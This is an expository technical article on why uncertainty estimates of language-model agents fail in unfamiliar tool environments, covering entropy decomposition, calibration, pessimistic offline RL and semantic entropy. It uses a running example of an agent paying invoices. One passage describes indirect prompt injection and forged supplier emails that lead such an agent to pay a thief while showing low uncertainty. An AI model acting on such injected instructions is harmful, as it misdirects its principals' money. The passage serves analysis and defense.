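# Why uncertainty estimates of language-model agents break down in open-ended tool environments

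## What would it mean for an agent to know that a situation is unfamiliar?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Many of its actions are calls to tools, which are other programs that search the web, read a mailbox, query a database or move money. The model did not write the text or data that a tool returns, and this output may resemble nothing in its training. Engineers therefore compute uncertainty estimates, numbers that indicate how far to trust the agent's next step, and use them to decide when it should go ahead, look for more information, ask a person or stop. Some also build in pessimism by having the agent choose the action with the best lower bound on its value instead of the best estimate. These methods work only if the estimated uncertainty rises when the situation is new. In this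 practical sense, an agent "knows" that a situation is unfamiliar if some quantity available before it acts is higher than it would be in a familiar one.

### The agent loop

A manufacturing company might let an agent pay its invoices. The agent has an email reader, a payment tool and a database of suppliers' bank details and payment terms. Nobody can recall a payment once the tool has sent it. On an ordinary day, the agent looks up an invoice, reads the supplier's record, checks the mailbox for correspondence and pays.

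Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write this cycle in symbols:

$$A_i \sim P_{\pi,\mathcal{T}}(\,\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad E_i = h(E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}, A_i), \qquad O_i \sim P(\,\cdot \mid A_i, E_i)$$

The language model $\pi$ samples the action $A_i$ from a distribution that depends on the set of tools $\mathcal{T}$, the previous state $E_{i-1}$ and the last tool output $O_{i-1}$. The function $h$ adds the latest exchange to the agent's log and updates any outside system that the action affects, so a payment lowers the bank balance at this point. The environment produces the new tool output $O_i$ from a distribution $P$ that is separate from the model. Replies from a human user also count as $O_i$. The trajectory is the sequence of all actions, states and outputs.

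The state $E_i$ consists of the log, which the agent can read in full, and the actual condition of the systems it works on, which it can observe only through the tools. The second part includes whether the account number in the supplier database still belongs to the supplier.

If entropy, the average surprise of a random draw, serves as the measure of uncertainty $U$, the total for a trajectory of $T$ turns breaks up into a sum:

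$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i) \,\big]$$

Here $E_0$ is the task and $O_0$ is the user's opening request. The model's output probabilities give the action term, if one has access to them, but not the term for tool outputs. Running a tool output back through the model to compute its probability gives only the model's estimate of $P$, and Oh and colleagues found such estimates far off even for a simulated user's messages. According to Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, no introspection on the model can capture the uncertainty that comes from noisy tools and changing environments. The paying agent can thus assign a probability close to 1 to "pay" as its next action even when the account number it was given is wrong.

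### Three ways to depart from training

Suppose the database returns a kind of record that was absent from the model's training data. The supplier has sold its unpaid invoices to a lender, and the record names the lender as payee. The rule for a correct payment hasn't changed, since the money still goes to whoever is owed it. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines in the standard way as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. The definition is harder to apply when the new records lie entirely outside the range of the old ones. Training then established no relation between such records and correct answers, so there is nothing to compare the current relation with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure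 of a changed relation is ill-defined in this case.

The reverse case is concept shift, in which the input looks the same as before but the right answer has changed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, has a task very close to the running example. A supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to register a payment of 86,400 to a bearings supplier and to approve it if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The approval table, the first file one would open, sets that limit at 100,000. However, a change notice dated 9 October lowered it to 50,000 from 15 October, and the request arrives on 19 October. The assistant should therefore register the payment, leave it unapproved and refer it to the finance manager. A week earlier, it should have approved the same invoice from the same supervisor. An agent that reads only the table finds nothing unusual about the request.

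A change in the meaning of a single field can leave even less trace. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from an Amazon warehouse system in which a data source switched without notice from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75). A monitoring program that reviewed logs in batches caught the switch because the whole distribution of values had moved. The paying agent can't see that distribution from within one task. If the early-payment discount in the supplier database changes from 2 to 0.02, both valid entries, and the agent still reads it as a percentage, it deducts 17.28 from an 86,400 invoice instead of 1,728. Actions can change meaning too. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes tool calls that remain valid in format after an update has changed their destination or effect.

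Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents notice faulty tool results by planting faults in the tools of six language models over 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they detected the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials with no planted fault. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference. The six models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and reporting a problem is not the same as estimating uncertainty. Still, when an agent doesn't remark on a wrong value, there is little reason to expect that its uncertainty estimate changed.

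The remaining kind of departure is one that someone causes deliberately. For example, an email arrives in the supplier's name, on the supplier's letterhead, with new bank details for the invoice due tomorrow. This kind of fraud, called business email compromise, cost its reported victims 3 billion dollars in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet-crime complaints. If the target is an agent, the attacker can also put instructions to the model itself in the message. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for misleading text or instructions that reach an agent through a tool. Covariate and concept shift describe change in general and don't include an opponent, whereas a fraudster has every reason to choose wording that looks routine. A good forgery therefore lacks even the visible difference that set the lender's record apart from earlier ones. Oh and colleagues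 concede that their formulation may not suit such cases, and that an agent facing hostile tool outputs may need to represent explicitly how far it trusts each piece of evidence.

### Unfamiliar, likely to be wrong, costly if wrong

An agent can get the answer right even in an unfamiliar situation. For example, an invoice may have a layout the agent has never seen but show the amount and account number clearly. Familiar situations can also lead to mistakes, as when a payment reminder matches two open invoices from the same supplier for the same amount. Every accounts department has seen this, but an agent that has to pick one invoice will still be wrong about half the time.

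Uncertainty estimates often confuse unfamiliarity with uncertainty between known options. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with image classifiers. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs can label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats. Its score measures uncertainty between the two labels, and its training gave it no incentive to learn whether either label applies. A language model's training covers far more of the world than a cat-dog classifier's, but the same problem can occur wherever the score measures uncertainty among options already being considered. For example, an agent choosing between two bank accounts may show no uncertainty if a forged email specifies which one to use.

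Cost is a further question. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, build it into the definition of uncertainty. Let $z$ be the unknown fact, $p$ the agent's beliefs about it, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when $z$ is true. Uncertainty is then the loss that the agent expects from its best available action:

$$h[p] = \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big]$$

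Suppose an agent puts the probability that an account number is genuine at 90%, a misdirected payment loses the full sum, and holding an invoice for a day costs a flat 500. Paying an invoice of 86,400 has an expected loss of 8,640, so the agent should hold it, and its uncertainty, defined as the expected loss of its best action, is 500. With the same belief, paying an invoice of 400 has an expected loss of 40, so the agent should pay, and its uncertainty is 40. Paying the larger invoice becomes the better choice only if the probability is above about 99.4%. The same definition gives variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Entropy is therefore a sensible measure for a forecaster but a doubtful one for an agent deciding whether to pay invoices.

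The definition is limited because, as Bickford Smith and colleagues note, the best action under an agent's beliefs can be a bad one if those beliefs do not match reality. If the forged email raises the agent's belief to 99.9%, the expected loss from paying drops to 86.40, and paying the thief becomes the best action under those beliefs.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The uncertainty that ought to rise in unfamiliar situations is called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the situation itself. *JUCAL* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of answers. The two matching invoices are a case of aleatoric uncertainty, and the lender's record is a case of epistemic uncertainty. The distinction has practical appeal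 because an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, while a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the matter over.

There is a standard formula. Let $\theta$ stand for one version of the model that is plausible given the training data. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for how much the versions disagree:

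$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, the mutual information, is the epistemic part. If two equally plausible versions of a model both give even odds that an account is genuine, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version is certain that the account is genuine and the other is certain that it is not, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. Lin and colleagues describe a problem with applying this formula to language models. A company deploys one version, and if that version is treated as the only plausible one, the mutual information is zero and all of the model's uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even the part due to missing knowledge.

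Researchers disagree about how to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, ask how much epistemic uncertainty there is when two versions of a model contradict each other. The disagreement formula gives the maximum. A rival definition, which counts the versions that remain plausible, gives close to none because only two are left. Under a third, based on distance from the training data, the answer depends on where the case lies. The distinction is even harder to draw for an agent that can ask questions. The agent can't tell from the current log whether the emailed bank details are genuine, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric, but it could find out by phoning the supplier, which makes it epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations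 between 0.8 and 0.999.

The objection that matters most for unfamiliar situations comes from Bickford Smith and colleagues. They list among the field's misleading ideas the claim that epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. If they are right, calling an estimate "epistemic" is not enough reason to trust it in unfamiliar situations, and somebody has to measure whether it rises there. Researchers are still proposing replacements for the epistemic–aleatoric split. One of these, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), builds the comparison with outside evidence into the definition of risk. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves would keep the two words as shorthand, provided that whoever uses them says what the estimate is for.

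### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties decide whether an estimate is any good, and an estimate can have either one without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the payments to which the agent gives a 70% chance of being correct, 70% are correct. Researchers usually summarise the gap as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ cases into bins by stated confidence and average the difference between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighting each by its number of cases $n_b$:

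$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

If the agent makes 100 payments, rates each one at 90%, and gets 90 right, its ECE is zero, which is perfect. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because the ratings are all the same and can't help the company choose which ten to hold back. Suppose a second agent rates the 90 correct payments at 60% and the ten wrong ones at 50%. Its ECE is worse, at 0.41, but its AUROC is 1, and holding back every payment rated below 55% would stop all ten wrong payments and no correct ones. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for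 Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes the Brier score, the mean squared gap between rating and outcome, as reflecting both the property ECE measures and the one AUROC measures. Lower Brier scores are better, and the first agent scores 0.09 against the second's 0.169, even though the first agent's ratings are useless for deciding which payments to hold back.

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. The first agent's ten failures might be exactly the ten invoices that suppliers had sold to lenders. If half of next month's invoices are of that kind and the agent still rates everything at 90%, only half its payments will be correct and its ECE will rise from zero to 0.4, even though the agent has not changed.

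### Four kinds of estimate

The following four uncertainty estimates all depend on what one or more models compute after reading the tool output, without independent access to the systems behind the tools. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing and takes the entropy over the groups, so it is low when the samples agree. Verbalized confidence is the probability of being right that a model states, in words or numbers, when asked. An ensemble measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several models or several value estimates. Learned value uncertainty estimates how far off a value function's prediction could be, where a value function is a trained estimate of how well things will go from a given state or after a given action.

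## What must an uncertainty estimate guarantee before pessimism protects an agent?

Pessimism as a rule for choosing actions comes from offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, to collect as much reward as possible over a task. In the offline version, the learner has only a fixed set of past decisions and their results and can't try new actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with learning by trial and error. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real problems are offline because experiments would be unsafe, illegal or expensive. For example, an accounts department has years of records of invoices that clerks paid or held, but it won't pay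 fraudulent invoices as an experiment.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can go wrong when some actions have rarely been tried. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain why with a one-step problem in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Each action's estimate is the average of its recorded results, which vary around its true value with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is typically off by 1 after a single try and by 0.1 after 100 tries. Suppose 20 actions with a true value of 0 are each tried once, and one good action with a true value of 1 is tried 100 times. The highest of the 20 estimates averages about 1.87 and exceeds the good action's estimate in about 96% of cases. Trying the good action more often wouldn't help. Jin and colleagues call this problem spurious correlation because the same data produce both the estimation errors and the choice of action.

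A pessimistic learner subtracts more from estimates based on fewer records. If it subtracts three times the typical error from each estimate, the good action's estimate is still about 0.7, while the estimate most inflated by chance among the other actions falls to about −1.1.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for tasks of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It works backwards from the last step. For a state $x$ and action $a$ at step $h$, it estimates from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the state that comes next. Call this estimate $(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(x,a)$, and write $\mathbb{B}_h$ without the hat for the same calculation with the true rewards and transitions. The algorithm subtracts an error bound $\Gamma_h$:

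$$\hat Q_h(x,a) = (\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(x,a) - \Gamma_h(x,a)$$

It clips the result to the range possible with the remaining steps, picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, stores that maximum as the state's value $\hat V_h(x)$, and moves back one step.

The protection depends on one condition:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{D}}\Big(\big|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(x,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(x,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(x,a)\ \text{ for all } x, a, h\Big) \ge 1-\xi$$

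With $\xi$ at 5%, at least 95% of the datasets that the collection process could have produced must give bounds that are all correct together. The words "for all" stand inside the probability, so it isn't enough for each bound to be correct 95% of the time. If the condition holds, then with the same probability the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by no more than

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(x) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(x) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

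The expectation runs over the states and actions that the best policy would meet. Error bounds for everything else have dropped out.

### The proof for a single decision

The reason they drop out is easiest to see with one decision. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of an action, $\hat Q(a)$ the estimate before any subtraction, and $\Gamma(a)$ the error bound, with $|\hat Q(a) - Q(a)| \le \Gamma(a)$ for every action. The agent takes $\hat a$, the action with the highest $\hat Q(a) - \Gamma(a)$. The truly best action is $a^*$. Then:

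$$\begin{aligned}
Q(\hat a) &\ge \hat Q(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) && \text{(the bound is valid at } \hat a)\\
&\ge \hat Q(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) && \text{(the agent chose } \hat a)\\
&\ge Q(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*) && \text{(the bound is valid at } a^*)
\end{aligned}$$

So the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$.

The proof uses the condition in opposite directions on its first and last lines. On the first line, the estimate for the chosen action must be at most $\Gamma$ too high, and on the last, the estimate for the best action must be at most $\Gamma$ too low. Underestimating the best action by more than this makes the agent pass over something good, but overestimating the chosen action is more dangerous because nothing then limits how bad that action can be. Nobody knows beforehand which action will be $\hat a$, so the designer has to ensure that the condition holds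 for every action. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, use the same three lines to analyse a controller for a chemical reactor. They note that the assumption is most demanding at the chosen action, since the controller selected it for its high score.

Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that any action with a decent value and a small error bound can replace $a^*$ in the comparison. For the agent that pays invoices, the natural choice is holding. The top two lines then guarantee that whatever the agent does is worth at least the lower bound on holding, even if it knows very little about the payment, as long as the error bound on the payment is large enough to reflect that uncertainty.

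For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues split the loss into errors along the agent's own path and errors along the best policy's path. A valid $\Gamma$ ensures that the penalised estimates are never too high, so only errors along the best policy's path can add to the loss. This requires $\Gamma$ to be valid even in states that the agent reaches but the records don't contain.

### What the records must cover

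A guarantee of $2\Gamma$ is worth little if $\Gamma$ is large along the best policy's path. Its size there depends on data coverage, which is how well the records represent the states and actions that matter. Much of the older theory required the records to cover every policy that the learner might consider. For invoices, that would mean an archive with plenty of payments to thieves. Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. In the version that Yin and colleagues give, with $d_h^{\mu}$ for how often the recorded policy visits a state and action and $d_h^{\pi^*}$ for how often the best policy does,

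$$d_h^{\mu}(s,a) > 0 \quad \text{wherever} \quad d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a) > 0$$

An archive of competent clerks' work can satisfy this even if none of the clerks ever paid a forged invoice. But it must include some held invoices, because a good policy sometimes holds them.

Coverage is a demand on the data, and validity is a demand on $\Gamma$. Where the archive is rich, $\Gamma$ can be small. Where the archive is empty, $\Gamma$ has to be large, and nothing in the data makes it so automatically. Jin and colleagues get the right behaviour by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features $\phi(x,a)$. Their bound is

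$$\Gamma_h(x,a) = \beta\,\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^{\top} \Lambda_h^{-1}\, \phi(x,a)}$$

where $\Lambda_h$ adds up the features in the records and $\beta$ sets the scale. If every combination of state and action has a feature of its own, this reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the combination occurs in the records. A combination that never occurs gets the full $\beta$, one that occurs 99 times gets a tenth of it, and one that occurs 9,999 times gets a hundredth. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the resulting guarantee except by a factor that depends on the number of features and the length of the task. But the formula sees only the features. If an altered account number leaves them unchanged, the forged invoice gets the same $\Gamma$ as the thousands of genuine ones it resembles.

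Pessimism can't make up for missing coverage of good behaviour. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises estimating coverage before deployment and not deploying a learned policy where coverage is poor.

The theorem also assumes that the data came from the same environment in which the agent is deployed, a condition Jin and colleagues call compliance. The recorded actions may come from any source, even an adversary, but the rewards and next states must follow the same rules that will apply in deployment. The guarantee still holds if the clerk whose actions were recorded made bad choices, but not if the fields in a supplier database have since changed meaning or a thief can now edit the records.

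### An altered account number

For example, an agent estimates the value of paying an invoice at 10 and the value of holding it at 4, with an error bound of 1 on the value of holding. The lower bounds are then $10 - \Gamma$ for paying and 3 for holding, so the agent holds the invoice only if $\Gamma$ for paying exceeds 7.

Suppose someone has altered the account number, so the true value of paying is −100. The value estimate is wrong by 110, so a valid $\Gamma$ must be at least 110 for paying. If the uncertainty estimate is only 2, the supposed lower bound for paying is 8, and the agent pays. Holding was the best action and had an error bound of 1, so a valid $\Gamma$ would have limited the loss to 2. If holding is really worth 4, the actual loss is 104. The proof fails at its first line, which requires the true value of paying, −100, to be at least 8.

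A $\Gamma$ of 8 would also be invalid, but it would have stopped the payment, so validity is enough for protection but not necessary. This decision requires $\Gamma$ to be above 7 for the altered invoice and below 7 for ordinary invoices. The table applies different error bounds to two invoices, one genuine and one altered. The agent estimates the value of paying either invoice at 10, but paying the genuine one is worth 10 and paying the altered one is worth −100. Holding either is worth 4, with an error bound of 1 unless the table gives another figure.

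| Error bounds | Γ for paying the genuine invoice | Γ for paying the altered invoice | What the agent does | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and small where it can be | 1 | 110 | Pays the genuine one, holds the altered one | 14 |
| Too small on the unfamiliar case | 1 | 2 | Pays both | −90 |
| Equally large for every action, including holding | 1,000 | 1,000 | Pays both | −90 |
| Large for every payment | 110 | 110 | Holds both | 8 |
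| Ranked backwards | 9 | 2 | Holds the genuine one, pays the altered one | −96 |

Chan and colleagues measured what happens when the penalty for unfamiliar actions is missing or too weak. They simulated start-ups of a polymer reactor, using a controller trained on 95 of 100 recorded start-ups. The controller could set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 kelvin, but the records covered only 340.1 to 344.4. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a standard deviation $\sigma$ with every prediction, estimated the value of each setting. The controller maximised this estimate minus $\kappa\sigma$, with a small additional penalty for abrupt changes. Of 15 start-ups, 13 failed without the uncertainty penalty ($\kappa = 0$) and none failed at $\kappa = 3$.

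This penalty works because $\sigma$ grows away from the data. The median $\sigma$ was 4.3 on held-out recorded runs, and it approaches about 481 far from the records. This rise comes from the model's built-in assumption about how quickly the data become less informative with distance, and the records provide no evidence for that assumption in regions they don't cover. An older version of the controller used a different penalty, the error of a neural network trained to reproduce familiar inputs. In one recorded state, that penalty varied by only 0.024 across all possible actions, while the value estimate varied by 247, so the penalty could change the choice only between actions with nearly equal value estimates. Even so, removing it led to four failures in 15 runs.

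Making $\Gamma$ larger doesn't by itself fix the problem. If the agent subtracts 1,000 from every action, including holding, the ranking doesn't change and the agent still pays the thief. The bounds are all valid, but the theorem then limits the loss only to 2,000. If $\Gamma$ is large for payments alone, the agent never pays anyone. This looks acceptable in the table because half the invoices are altered. Each genuine invoice it holds costs 6 and each altered one it stops saves 104, so holding everything beats paying everything only if more than about 5.5% of invoices are altered. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) gives a formal example of similar overcaution, using a one-step problem constructed so that, at some level of pessimism, the learned policy is almost certain to choose badly in at least one test state. Its subtitle gives the broader conclusion that the structure of the pessimism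 matters more than its amount.

The backwards ranking does worse than no penalty. It can arise when a genuine invoice has an odd layout and the forger has copied a familiar one. Rescaling can't correct the ranking, because any factor that raises the altered invoice's $\Gamma$ above 7 leaves the genuine invoice's $\Gamma$ higher still. In the previous section's terms, rescaling can improve calibration but not discrimination.

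An agent can also have a correct set of possibilities but apply pessimism to it in the wrong way. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) compares two rules. The first picks the action whose worst possible value is highest. The second finds the possibility under which the best action is worth least, then picks the best action under that possibility. For example, an agent may have to decide whether to pay or hold a less urgent invoice. If the invoice is genuine, paying is worth 4 and holding 3.9. If someone has altered it, paying is worth −100 and holding 4.1. Under the first rule, the agent holds the invoice and loses only 0.1 if it is genuine. Under the second, the agent assumes the invoice is genuine, because the best action is then worth 4 instead of 4.1, and so it pays, which is worth −100 if the invoice was altered.

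### Choosing among many actions

The requirement that all bounds hold together can look excessive for an agent whose bounds are right 95% of the time. But consider 20 possible actions whose bounds fail independently, each with a probability of 5%. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Selecting the action with the highest lower bound makes matters worse. Suppose all 20 actions have the same true value and the same $\Gamma$, and a bound fails only when its estimate is too high. The agent then chooses the action with the largest overestimate, so if any of the 20 bounds fails, the chosen action's bound fails. Across all actions, 95% of the bounds would be valid, but only 36% would be valid for the actions the agent took. An average over all cases, such as expected calibration error, can therefore look excellent even when most of the agent's chosen actions are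 overrated.

Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty. At $\kappa = 3$, each lower bound holds with 99.87% probability if the model is calibrated, but the controller compares several hundred settings before each move. With 300 independent bounds, at least one would fail about a third of the time. The true failure rate should be lower because similar settings have similar errors, but the 99.87% still doesn't apply to the setting the controller picks. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends pessimism from average reward to other measures of risk in one-step problems. There too, the loss depends only on the error bound of the best policy, provided that the bounds hold for all policies at once.

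If we know how the errors are distributed, we can keep the chance that any of 20 bounds fails to at most 5% by setting each one to fail only 0.25% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. With normally distributed errors, this raises $\Gamma$ from 1.64 standard deviations to 2.81, and even a million actions would need only about 5.3. The number of actions is therefore less of an obstacle than knowing whether errors five standard deviations out are as rare as the normal distribution implies. A single kind of forgery that fools the model every time is enough to make them more common.

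### What carries over to a language-model agent

The three-line proof uses only algebra, so it doesn't require linear features, a particular kind of model or even reinforcement learning. If a language-model agent lists five possible tool calls, each with a value estimate and a valid error bound, then the value of the call with the highest lower bound is within $2\Gamma$ of the best of the five. A fallback whose value the agent knows well, such as holding, is also useful here.

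Many language-model agents have no value estimate, and the usual uncertainty scores aren't in units of value. Semantic entropy is measured in bits, so a designer has to choose a conversion rate before subtracting it from a value estimate, and the reactor's older penalty shows how far off such a rate can be. Verbalized confidence is easier to convert if the stakes are known. If a payment is worth 10 when the account is right and −100 when it is wrong, its expected value exceeds the lower bound of 3 for holding only when the probability that the account is right is above 93.6%. But the agent would need a valid lower bound on that probability, and a stated confidence is only an estimate of it.

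According to Jiang and Xie, error bounds for individual cases are also difficult to obtain outside linear models. A common shortcut is to use the last layer of a neural network as the features in the linear formula, but this breaks the guarantee. The $1-\xi$ in the validity condition also has no clear meaning for a language model. It is a probability over repeated draws of a dataset from a defined process in the deployed environment. A language model's training text wasn't drawn this way, and most of it doesn't record what happened when someone took an action in this company's systems.

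The theory also assumes that the learner sees the whole state, whereas an agent sees only its log and tool outputs. The entire log can serve as the state, but Jiang and Xie explain that coverage must then hold for whole histories. If a good policy is at most twice as likely as the policy that generated the data to take any given action, the ratio for a history of 20 actions can reach $2^{20}$, or about a million. The data needed can grow in proportion to this ratio.

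Treating the log as the state also makes the true value an average over all the situations in which the agent would have read the same text. If 1% of the invoices that look like this one are altered, paying is worth 8.9 on average. An estimate of 10 with a $\Gamma$ of 2 is then valid, and the agent is right to pay, although it will sometimes pay a thief. If thieves learn that such invoices go through and the share rises to 20%, the average value falls to −12. The agent still reads the same text, so a $\Gamma$ computed from it is still 2, but a valid $\Gamma$ would now have to be at least 22.

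## Why can semantic entropy be low when the agent is wrong?

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning before computing their entropy. Ordinary entropy counts every wording as a separate outcome. In the paper's example, a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms), and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Grouping the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

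### Sampling, grouping and entropy

The algorithm has three steps. First, the model generates several answers to the prompt $x$, with some randomness in its choice of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use ten. Second, a grouping step puts two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other is false. The comparison includes the question, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing. Kuhn and colleagues give this job to a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment, and its judgements were right for 92.7% of hand-labelled cases from one set of questions and 95.5% from another. The third step computes the entropy over the groups $c$:

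$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

The probability of a group, $p(c \mid x)$, is the sum of the model's probabilities for the answers in it, rescaled so that the group probabilities add up to 1. If the provider doesn't disclose the model's probabilities, the share of samples in each group can be used instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

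Suppose an agent proposes a payment for the same invoice ten times. Five proposals name one account, three name a second and two name a third. The semantic entropy is then

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

If all ten name the same account, it is $-1 \cdot \ln 1 = 0$, whether or not that account belongs to the supplier.

Zero entropy is worse for a pessimistic agent than low entropy, because no conversion rate can turn it into a positive error bound $\Gamma$. In the earlier example of the altered account number, the agent holds the invoice only if $\Gamma$ for paying exceeds 7. If the designer converts entropy into $\Gamma$ at a rate of 7 per nat, the agent holds the invoice when the ten proposals split 5, 3 and 2. When all ten name the thief's account, $\Gamma$ is zero, so the agent pays.

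Semantic entropy is sometimes zero because there are too few samples. If the model would name a different account 5% of the time, ten samples will miss this about 60% of the time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) corrects for this by replacing the raw counts with a Bayesian estimate. If there are two possible accounts and every split between them is equally plausible before sampling, ten identical proposals give an expected entropy of 0.25 nats instead of 0. The full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, and needs 59% as many samples to detect errors equally well. However, if the model would name the wrong account every time, more samples only bring the estimate closer to zero.

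### Arbitrary and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. An error is arbitrary if the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model may correctly name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and name a different variant of the same protein on the next. Their claim does not cover errors that a model has learned from false training data, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Farquhar repeated the point in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

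Within these limits, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones well. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations made up a large part of these models' errors.

They also report that the method carries over to new kinds of question because it isn't trained on labelled examples of errors. A rival detector that was trained on such examples got worse when the test questions came from a different source. But whether an agent's samples will disagree in an unfamiliar situation still depends on the model that produces them.

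In these tests, the models answered from memory. A model that lacks a fact may guess differently each time, and semantic entropy measures that variation. An agent that has just read a supplier's record bases all ten of its sampled answers on that record. If someone has altered the account number, a model that copies accurately will give the thief's account number all ten times, so semantic entropy will be low even though the answer is wrong.

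### How often wrong answers agree

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often this blind spot occurs. They sampled answers from four language models on seven datasets, including ambiguous trivia questions, financial summaries and images of handwritten cheques. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples for a query fall into a single meaning group. This happened for 39% of the queries that led to hallucinated answers on the trivia questions (AmbigQA) and 99% on the financial summaries, with the other datasets in between.

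This severely weakened detection. With GPT-4.1-mini, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of at most 0.504 (0.5 is chance) on the five datasets that included a text or an image to read, compared with 0.631 on AmbigQA, which has neither. But the AUROC was also only 0.508 on a set of finance and law questions without documents, so having a document in the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

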